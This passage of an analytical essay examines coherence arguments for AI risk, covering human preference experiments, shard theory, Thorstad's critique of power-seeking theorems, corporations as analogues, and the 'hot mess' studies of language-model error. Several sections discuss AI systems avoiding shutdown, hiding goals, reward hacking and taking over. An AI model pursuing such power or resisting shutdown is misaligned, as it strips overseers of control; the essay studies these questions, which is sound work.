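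An invented participant shows how such choices can conflict. In one round she can have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or a proportional mix, and she picks 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are reversed, and she picks 40 blue and 20 red. Each choice would have used only 80 per cent of her budget in the other round (40/100 + 20/50 = 0.8 in the first), so each time she passed over a mix that would have left room for more points. No utility function that always favours more points fits both choices.

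The score that Choi and colleagues report measures how far all of a person's budgets would have to shrink before such contradictions disappeared. The invented participant's budgets would have to shrink by 20 per cent, so she scores 0.8, whereas a fully consistent person scores 1. The shortfall can also be expressed in money. In the earlier round she could have had 60 blue and 20 red points, which is her later choice plus 20 blue points worth €5 if the computer draws blue.

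The real participants averaged 0.881. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659, so people were about two-thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. About 23 per cent of the real participants had no contradictions, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested for treating someone as a utility maximizer. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

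The loss of 12 per cent of the participants' money was hypothetical. One large contradiction can also lower the score, even if the other choices fit together well.

Still, inconsistency may cost people money outside the laboratory. Choi and colleagues found that when the person who managed a household's finances had a consistency score one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, even with income, education and occupation held constant. This correlation, from 517 households in the main analysis, doesn't show that consistency made anyone richer. If consistency does make people richer, humans would face the pressure that coherence arguments describe, though only weakly.

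A high score also doesn't mean that a person chooses sensibly. Someone who puts every point in the blue account scores a perfect 1, even in rounds where blue is the more expensive colour. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy that swapped the colours, and the average score fell to 0.733. The test also allows any utility function over pairs of payoffs, not just expected utility, so a person could make the Allais choices every time and still score 1.

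### Do people have cyclic preferences?

A cycle is a more serious failure, because a person with cyclic preferences has no utility function at all. In 1969 Tversky reported finding such cycles in people. His five gambles ran from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4. People tended to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked almost the same. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was obvious, and some people switched to the safer gamble, which completed the cycle.

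Tversky showed people each pair of gambles 20 times, and they did not always choose the same one. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that this rule can make a person's preferences look cyclic when they aren't.

In their example, a student regularly lets his adviser choose between two places to meet. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each in 20 cases out of 30. By Tversky's rule, her preferences are cyclic. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place nearer to her classroom, so her ranking on any given day is transitive.

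If a person always chooses by some transitive ranking, even one that varies from day to day, the frequencies of her choices must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. A second adviser chooses A over B in 90 per cent of cases, B over C in 90 per cent, and A over C in 70 per cent. His sum is 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices, even though he looks more consistent than the first adviser.

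Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to many other studies of people and animals, and found about as many violations as chance would produce. Passing the test doesn't prove that every ranking was transitive, because the test could miss an occasional cycle. But later experiments also suggest that preferences are transitive. According to the 2016 article *Risky decision making*, recent attempts to repeat Tversky's study did not reproduce his pattern. The question is not entirely settled. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor note that early replications had supported Tversky, and they re-examine six replications with a model that allows people to be either transitive or intransitive.

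So Grace's fruit lover, whose preferences form one fixed cycle that a trader could exploit forever, is probably a poor model of a human being. A person's ranking seems more often to change with her circumstances.

### When the outcome loses its value

Psychologists who study learning call an action "goal-directed" if an animal does it less once its outcome has lost value, and "habitual" if the animal carries on regardless. The standard test comes from experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they fed the rats pellets and made them ill afterward, so the rats came to dislike the pellets.

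When these rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less than other rats did. They had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike. Adams also found that more training could remove this flexibility. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the illness pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

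Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce the same change in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through longer training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. A joint study by four laboratories in 2022 also found no overall effect of longer training.

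People do have habits. In a 2011 experiment, cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate about as much week-old popcorn as fresh. A few days of button-pressing may be too little to form a habit, and people with time to think can often override one they already have. When experimenters force people to answer very quickly, old responses come back.

A rat can be goal-directed in this sense without being anything like a utility maximizer. It only needs to connect one action with one outcome and notice when it no longer wants that outcome. A person might pass the test for every snack in a shop and still contradict herself about which she likes best. Grace's house-tidying machine would fail the test because it acts only from habit and has no outcome that it could come to value less. The failed experiments therefore suggest that humans are far from weak pseudo-agents. Although their preferences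 may be inconsistent, they readily adjust what they do to get what they currently want.

### Many drives in one person

Some AI researchers think all human values depend on circumstances in roughly the way the adviser's ranking did. Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed this account, called shard theory, in 2022. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened. According to the summary in *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, a shard is more active in situations like those in which it formed. For example, a child who has often enjoyed sweets in her grandmother's kitchen may want them badly there and never think of them at school.

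*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) uses this account to argue against the idea that advanced AI systems will have permanent final goals and maximize one fixed utility function. Its main evidence is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped an animal's genes to spread, but it produced animals with fear, playfulness, friendship and love instead of animals that try to spread their genes. Humans value friendship and love for their own sake. The essay infers that a powerful selection process tends to create many separate values rather than one overriding goal, though it calls its conclusions low-confidence speculation.

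This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a person can have many values and still have one utility function. Someone may care about both friendship and play and always trade an hour of one for two hours of the other. The essay's argument works only if these exchange rates also change from one situation to another. The Allais choices and the budget lines give some support for this, but an evening of choices on a computer covers only a small part of life.

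A bundle of drives may also act much like a single agent. Turner, whom the essay quotes, compares utility to a "measuring stick" that helps people coordinate their drives, or "shards". For example, a woman who loves dogs and diamonds will end up with neither if she sells her dog cheaply whenever she passes a jeweller and buys it back at full price whenever she hears barking. Settling on a rough price for each would stop the losses. But Turner doubts that this would give her one utility function for every situation, let alone preferences about dogs throughout the universe.

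The same means can serve conflicting drives. The couple in Grace's parked car want to go to different places, but both have a use for a full tank of petrol. Likewise, a person's desires for comfort, fame and her children's safety may conflict at the weekend but all give her a reason to earn more during the week. This may be why humans seem so much like maximizers despite their contradictions, which matter least in the pursuit of resources.

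A commenter on *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* suggested that values that appear to change might follow some fixed but very abstract aim. The reply was essentially Shah's point about the twitching robot, a fair answer to the most general version of the suggestion. But sometimes a simple fixed aim does explain the apparent changes, as it did for the adviser. "Meet close to my classroom" is short, and it would predict her choice if she moved to a new building.

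Another commenter, on *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, expected the AI system that decides humanity's fate, for better or worse, to be a coherent maximizer of expected utility. The example of human minds can't settle whether that's right, because it depends on whether coherent systems outcompete other systems, and humans have never had to compete with a coherent system.

### Romance and the universe

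Few people try to control everything, which may seem odd if they want things and know that power would help. Perhaps they are too incoherent to follow their goals that far, or perhaps they are coherent enough but would have to give up too much in the attempt.

Grace rejects taking over the universe to find romance because the plan is "super duper duper expensive and hard", so her example favours an explanation based on the effort and resources required. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose finding romance is worth 100 to her and failing to find it is worth nothing. She has a 99 per cent chance of romance if a takeover succeeds and no chance if it fails.

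| Plan | Chance of romance | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dating | 60% | 5 | 55 |
| Takeover by one person | almost 0% | 80 | about −80 |
| Free takeover that works half the time | 49.5% | 0 | 49.5 |
| Cheap takeover that works 90% of the time | 89.1% | 10 | 79.1 |

A perfectly coherent maximizer with these numbers would go on dates in the first three cases, so its restraint would not come from incoherence. It would attempt a takeover as soon as one became as easy as in the bottom row.

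Incoherence might hold someone back even in the bottom row. On the shard account, a desire for romance mostly brings to mind plans that have gone with romance before, such as asking someone to dinner, so a person who wants romance may never think of taking over the universe. Or she may start and later lose interest. If people hold back because control is hard to get, more of them should seek it as it gets easier, whereas incoherent people should often still leave it alone. The difference matters for AI because greater capability makes a takeover easier but does not necessarily make a system more coherent.

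Another explanation, which holds even if takeover is easy and her preferences are coherent, is that she cares about the harm to everyone else. If she counts that harm as a loss of 1,000, the easy takeover scores about −921.

### From useful to catastrophic

That last explanation is central to Thorstad's case against the strong form of instrumental convergence, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things such as power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

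Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs this claim, but most of the arguments show only that power is useful. People don't always pursue what would be useful to them, as in his example of the bank he would not rob, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find world domination "rather unappealing".

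One way to close the gap is to argue that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that a system can have wrong goals without being dangerous. It might, for example, care slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous, it would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that disempowerment hardly counts. He doubts that training will produce errors that large in systems that understand human morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

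That exchange is weak evidence. It shows that a model can recognize a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but not what the model would do during a long task when nobody asks about such a plan. Thorstad himself notes that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would have good reason to hide it.

He then turns to mathematical results that Turner, the co-author of shard theory, published with colleagues in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can end up shut down or in one of two rooms where it keeps running, and it values these three states at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Four of the six possible orders rank a room highest, so they favour staying on. With 99 rooms, 99 per cent of the orders would. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind, and conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

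Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that an agent that likes to keep its options open might prefer to keep humans around. The counting argument can also be used to predict harmless behavior. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. So either the danger has an easy solution, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

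Thorstad's most important objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show what a real agent is likely to value. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 make a crime his favourite option. That doesn't make him lucky to be law-abiding, because the values he acquired through his upbringing weren't assigned at random.

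This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. The shuffling is easier to defend as a way to represent ignorance. If nobody knows what goals a system has learned, it makes sense to ask what would serve most goals. So the disagreement is largely about whether training resembles a decent upbringing. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give reasons to doubt that it does. Designers rewarded one system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to collect shields as protection against monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Thorstad answers that examples like these come from very simple systems, and that broader training should make such errors rarer.

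Someone who accepts most of Thorstad's criticisms can still defend a version of the risk argument. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about "a wide range of intelligent agents", but Carlsmith's premise, which Thorstad quotes, is only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If companies ran 100,000 capable systems and one in 1,000 lacked the restraint that Thorstad finds in people, 100 systems would lack it. Those 100 would not need to share a goal, and a takeover would have to be worth the effort and risk for only one of them. This defence gives up the claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe, but anyone making it has to show that a small minority could overpower everyone else, including all the other AI systems.

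### What conquerors show

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a truly general intelligence would examine its goals and seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply by pointing to the few people in history who had great power within reach. Some of them seem to have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination.

Alexander the Great was inconsistent, but he still pursued one aim across a continent for a decade. In 328 BC he killed his friend Cleitus in a drunken quarrel, and ancient writers describe his grief as immediate and extreme. By then he already ruled from Greece to Central Asia. He turned back in India two years later because his soldiers refused to go on, not because his own desires conflicted.

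Cases like his show that a pseudo-agent can seize enormous power, so lacking a single utility function is not a safeguard by itself. They don't show how often pseudo-agents will try, because historians write about the conquerors and not the billions of people with similar drives who never had an army. A fairer test would be to find what fraction of the people who could easily have taken much more power did so.

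Some powerful rulers and states have held back from further conquest. The Indian emperor Ashoka renounced wars of conquest after seeing the slaughter in Kalinga around 260 BC, though he kept Kalinga. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world. Its arsenal was small and its public was tired of war, so these practical limits may explain its restraint as well as conscience does.

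Even the most determined conquerors grew old and died. They also needed other people to fight for them, and those people could refuse, as Alexander's soldiers did. An AI system that could copy itself might face neither limit, so it might be able to do more than any human has, even if its goals were just as inconsistent.

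## A corporation: power with no agreed goal

Alexander turned back because his soldiers refused to go on. A corporation also works through people who want different things, but it can replace those who refuse and outlive everyone in it. Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 and went on selling computers. If disagreement among a system's parts kept it safe, large corporations should be among the safest powerful systems.

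### The argument with one word changed

Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the three-step argument for AI risk, and most of it still reads naturally. Goal-directed companies are valuable, and a company that contradicts itself loses money, so coherence arguments apply to it too. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals of humanity, and a company can aim to maximize revenue, just like the AI system in the original example. Finally, corporations can do far more than any individual, so they could take control of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating resources.

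Two claims about machine learning drop out: that training may produce goal-directed systems by accident, and that trained systems tend to end up with goals other than the intended ones. Grace says that the missing pieces "don't seem integral", which is debatable. Some people fear AI mainly because training could instil an alien goal that nobody can detect, so for them the argument about corporations lacks the central premise. A company's aims may be bad, but they come from human beings, and a court can demand e-mails that may reveal them.

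The conclusion of the rewritten argument is that corporations will very likely ruin the future. Grace agrees that it points to real problems, but people do not generally think they will end the world. So the original argument either proves too much or leaves out something that separates AI systems from companies. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later list, includes the same objection among its counterarguments.

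If the objection is right, Grace expects a future much like the present. Large systems are plainly goal-directed and seek power. Nobody knows their goals precisely or assumes the goals are coherent. These goals differ from humanity's, but they overlap enough that many people are glad the systems exist, and other organised groups can keep the resulting problems more or less under control.

### Three directors and a chemical plant

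A group can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in 2002. Their analysis generalised a puzzle legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a chemical plant. They all agree that they should build it if, and only if, it will make a profit and keep the river clean.

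| | Will it make a profit? | Will it keep the river clean? | Should we build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict one another. The board holds that the plant meets both conditions and that a plant meeting both should be built, but votes against building it.

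A better voting rule will not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, counts all members equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A board can avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions, for instance by letting one director make every decision.

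The contradiction can cost money. Suppose the board votes in March that the plant will be profitable and clean, so it buys land for $2 million. In June it votes on the plant itself, rejects it, and sells the land for $1.8 million. The company has lost $200,000 even though no director changed her mind.

One remedy is to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. The board is then consistent, but it may do something that none of its members wants. Suppose the directors add a third condition, that the town will accept the plant, and each director doubts a different condition. All three would vote against building. Yet each condition passes two to one, so the board builds the plant. A direct vote on building would have stopped the plant, but it would have contradicted the board's votes on the conditions.

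Preferences raise a similar problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose the directors rank three policies as follows:

- First director: expansion > dividends > cost-cutting
- Second director: dividends > cost-cutting > expansion
- Third director: cost-cutting > expansion > dividends

Two of the three directors prefer expansion to dividends, two prefer dividends to cost-cutting, and two prefer cost-cutting to expansion. A utility function could represent each director's ranking, but the board's majority preferences form the same kind of cycle as the fruit lover's.

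### Three chief executives

A company's goals can also conflict over time. Grace imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives "with different evaluations of everything". They don't scheme against one another, but the company tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next. The company wastes effort, like the two drivers who keep taking the wheel from each other.

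Suppose the company earns $9 million a week whoever is in charge. The first chief executive spends $3 million on looms, the second sells them for $2 million, and the third leaves textiles alone. After three weeks the company has no textile business to show for these reversals, but it still has $26 million, less than 4 per cent below the $27 million it would have had if nobody had bought any looms.

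All three chief executives have a use for money, so none of them undoes the others' work in earning it. *Corporations as paperclip profit maximizers* argues that a corporation has to bring in enough revenue to cover its bills, whatever its people want. This doesn't force a company to earn as much as possible, but it gives the companies that survive at least one aim in common.

A company's aim can be hard to infer from its decisions. *AI in Corporate Governance* describes an attempt to recover firms' objectives by training a machine on many of their investment and financing decisions. Most standard economic models failed to explain the data, because the machine learned from the managers to underestimate the cost of capital. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for several other explanations. Unlike the purchase and sale of the looms, errors that are always in the same direction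 do not cancel out. A company may therefore depart from the textbook objective and still push steadily one way.

### Conquests that the directors opposed

The English East India Company shows how much power a divided corporation can gain. Merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its 24 directors were based in London, and their letters could take half a year to reach the governors in India. By 1803 its private army had nearly 200,000 men.

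The directors mostly wanted trade and disliked paying for wars, and Parliament had declared in 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the nation's wishes and honour. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, went to war anyway. He defeated the kingdom of Mysore and then fought the Marathas, and his troops took Delhi in 1803. He lost his post in 1805, with the company deep in debt, but the company kept Delhi and much of the other territory he had taken.

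People in the company disagreed less about revenue. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the company went on collecting the land tax, which could make the famine worse without anyone in the company wanting one. Warren Hastings, then governor of Bengal, told the directors in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and that net collections in 1771 were nevertheless higher than in 1768. Some later historians put the deaths much lower.

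This was an exceptional company, with a royal charter and the support of the British state, so it doesn't show what corporations usually do. The state eventually brought it under control, which fits Grace's view that other organised groups can manage such problems. But the British government did not take over the company's rule until 1858, 101 years after the battle of Plassey made the company the leading power in Bengal.

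### Too small, too human or too divided

In reply to the comparison with corporations, Soares said that humans cannot combine into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, he would want somebody to give those corporations good values too. So he accepts that the rewritten argument would apply to a capable enough corporation, and denies only that real ones are that capable.

But step one defines "superhuman" as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and organisations easily meet that definition. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years to build the atomic bomb, and that the addition of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann "did not reduce it to an afternoon". An AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann presumably wouldn't have done so either. Soares's reply therefore requires AI systems to be far more capable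 than step one specifies.

Jenner and Treutlein include that assumption in their version of the argument. They expect developers to keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity, but they see no clear way for a corporation to become that powerful. A corporation has relatively few people, who only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. Walmart, one of the world's largest employers, has about 2.1 million workers, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide, whereas the number of copies of an AI system is limited mainly by the available computers. Jenner and Treutlein do think that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but if so, much more slowly than AI is improving.

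A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Grace's essay, pointed to two further differences. Employees' incentives often conflict, and they conflict more as a company grows and adds layers of management. Employees can also stop a company from doing something too objectionable, and large conspiracies tend to leak. Only the first is a form of incoherence. Employees' consciences could protect the public even if incoherence did not, because a perfectly coordinated company of decent people would still refuse to do terrible things.

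The commenter added that AI has no such problems coordinating with itself. That is too strong as a general rule, because copies with different tasks and information could still work against one another. But it is a serious possibility, since hundreds of AI agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

The comparison also leaves out the most powerful human organisations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* (2022) points out that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and that governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times. It is speculation that corporations might have such arsenals too if governments allowed it, but the East India Company did build an enormous army when the British state let it. A comment by the essay's author imagines a second Earth where no organisation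 is larger than a family. If people there asked visitors from our world whether larger organisations would be dangerous, the visitors would mislead them by describing only corporations.

Governments are weaker evidence for the AI argument than this may suggest, since none has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. The essay accepts this and leaves open whether their record supports the argument or undermines it. But their record makes it harder to cite human organisations as an example of power that turned out to be safe.

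### What the AI argument would have to add

Grace foresaw replies of this kind. Corporations might not destroy the world because the people in them can rein them in, or because corporations are not smart or coherent enough. She answers that anyone making the AI argument would then have to name the limit and explain why it will not also hold for AI systems.

Jenner and Treutlein do this fairly well for capability, but it is harder to do for coherence. According to the original argument, AI systems will face pressure to become coherent. But companies have faced competitors, auditors and hostile shareholders for centuries, and their boards still contradict themselves. AI systems may be easier to reform, because a developer can retrain a model, whereas a company can replace its directors but cannot edit what they want. This is a good reason to expect a difference, though we can't tell from it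 how large the difference will be.

Even if AI systems stay as divided as companies, their divisions may not protect anyone. Disagreement weakened the company with three chief executives only in textiles, where one of them undid another's work. Disagreement over conquest made the East India Company's direction depend on who held command in India, but it did little to slow the collection of revenue, which nearly everyone wanted. An AI system with many conflicting goals could likewise keep acquiring money or computing power if most of those goals gave it a use for them. Incoherence would make such a system safe only if some of its goals opposed gaining power and those goals prevailed when it had the chance.

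## Language models that fail differently each time: a wrong goal or a muddle?

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. If it makes a different mistake each time it repeats a task, its failures look more like a muddle than the pursuit of a wrong goal, whereas the risk argument is mainly about wrong goals.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. In his view, the usual argument for AI risk assumes the opposite, that a superintelligent system will be "supercoherent", or more coherent in its behaviour than any human or human institution. He noted that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they keep changing their aims and undermining their own plans. He also reasoned that acting only in pursuit of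 one goal is a very strict constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

### Ranking sixty entities

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, which came to 60 entities in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One of the five had also drawn up the list of organisms.)

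Sohl-Dickstein asked the judges of intelligence to consider what an entity was capable of and ignore how well it used that capability. He asked the judges of coherence how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. He meant these as three wordings of the same question. He did not tell the judges his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list of entities for each of them.

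When he averaged the rankings, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This held for living creatures, institutions and machines, and he reports the same trend among the people on the list. His essay shows the results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an outside summary, describes the correlation as strong for living creatures (including people) and machines, and moderate for institutions. The people were all of about average intelligence or above, because the person who listed them was uncomfortable naming anyone widely seen as stupid.

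The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

### Simple things are easier to describe

The judges may have been ranking simplicity rather than coherence. "It keeps the room at 68 degrees" describes nearly everything a thermostat does, whereas nobody could state Google's aims in one sentence. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, thinks the first two questions made the judges picture something with one specific aim, and that this is largely why they rated a thermostat as more coherent than Google. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a similar doubt, that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand less of what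 crows do.

The choice of institutions may also have produced part of the result. People tend to list well-known institutions, and an institution can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded. Institutions that are neither are rarely listed, so the less clever ones on the list will tend to be more single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated among institutions in general.

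Another objection is that the rankings are not reassuring even if they are correct. *Notes on the hot mess theory* quotes Lauro Langosco, who would rather ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment. Too much influence will kill people if it is directed at an outcome they can't choose, even if the system is muddled. The summary adds the example of the United States Congress, one of the least coherent institutions in the survey. If Congress had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted, it would presumably still seek the means to its various ends. If so, a system would need only moderate coherence to be dangerous.

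Sohl-Dickstein's own reasoning is consistent with this. He suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it coherently scores 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent coherently scores 30. The second system is less coherent but more than three times as effective. Customers pay for effectiveness, so companies have reason to increase effective capability even if coherence falls.

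### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the judges' opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average.

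error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence therefore ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average. Three toy models show what this measure leaves out. The correct output is 0 for all three. The second and third each have two possible outputs, which are equally likely.

| Output | Average output | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
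|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second and third models have the same error-incoherence, although the second model's error is 400 times as large as the third's. The first and second have the same error but opposite error-incoherence scores. So the measure describes what kind of error a model makes, regardless of how large the error is.

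Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. These models were at or near the frontier in the summer of 2025, and all of them can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. Other questions were about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

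The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set. On SWE-bench, each model attempted each of 500 repairs 30 times.

For a single software test, the formula has a surprising consequence. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model passes in a share p of its attempts. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing variance by error leaves

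error-incoherence = p

A model that fails the test once in 30 attempts scores 0.97 for incoherence, and a model that always fails scores 0. The measure therefore counts any rare failure on a single test as incoherent, whatever caused it.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues' most robust result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. On SWE-bench, it was also higher when models took more actions. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly identical error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

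The detailed results for the multiple-choice safety questions leave out the sets that showed no noticeable trend, which makes the pattern look more uniform than it was.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that goes wrong on one attempt may reason longer as a result.

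A larger reasoning budget had the opposite effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the models used some of the extra reasoning to catch their own mistakes.

Averaging answers worked better. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, its error-incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.75 and the error-incoherence to 43 per cent. But an agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and repeated.

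### Larger models

The theory predicts that larger models will be less coherent, but the results were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. They also ran the comparison on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.

| Models | Questions | Error-incoherence as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Easy | Fell |
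| Qwen3 | Hardest group | Stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise |
| Gemma 3 | Four of the five groups | Fell |
| Gemma 3 | Hardest group | Rose slightly |
| Llama 3 | Hardest group | Did not rise |

Larger models were often more consistent in their errors. On the hardest questions, the Qwen3 models' bias shrank with size about as fast as on the easy ones, but their variance shrank more slowly. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

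Error-incoherence can also rise when models improve a lot. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 4, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Error-incoherence doubles from 33 to 67 per cent, but the large model has half the variance and a quarter of the total error.

### Networks that imitate an optimizer

The clearest rise with size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a network learns the right target before it learns to pursue that target reliably, or the other way round. They used a mathematical surface shaped like a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. A hand-written program moved downhill across it in steps of fixed length, producing 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each.

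The researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, from scratch to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written as strings of digits. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, adding the network's predicted step to the position each time, and measured where each run finished relative to the bottom of the bowl.

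Larger networks had much less bias than smaller ones but only somewhat less variance, so variance made up more of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to keep up a long sequence of well-directed steps. Error-incoherence also rose in every network as the walk went on.

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a small network's bias comes from a lack of ability. A network that gets stuck halfway down the bowl is not aiming for the halfway point, so its bias is a poor model of a wrong goal. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison with misalignment. A commenter replied that the faster fall in bias is still some evidence that networks learn the right target first. The experiment supports this for a bowl with one lowest point and millions of correct examples, but nobody can give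 a model nearly that much guidance about human values.

Each network always took its most likely step, so two walks from the same point would have been identical. The variation was therefore between starting points, which is another difference from the language-model experiments, where it was between repeated attempts at one task.

### What the critics said and what the researchers conceded

In the first version of their work, Hägele and colleagues called their measure simply "incoherence". According to the critique, this name invited readers to confuse a share of error with incoherence in the everyday sense. Its example is a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. The formula counts nearly all of this model's error as incoherent, but the model is almost always right and could be extremely effective. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question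 would count as perfectly coherent.

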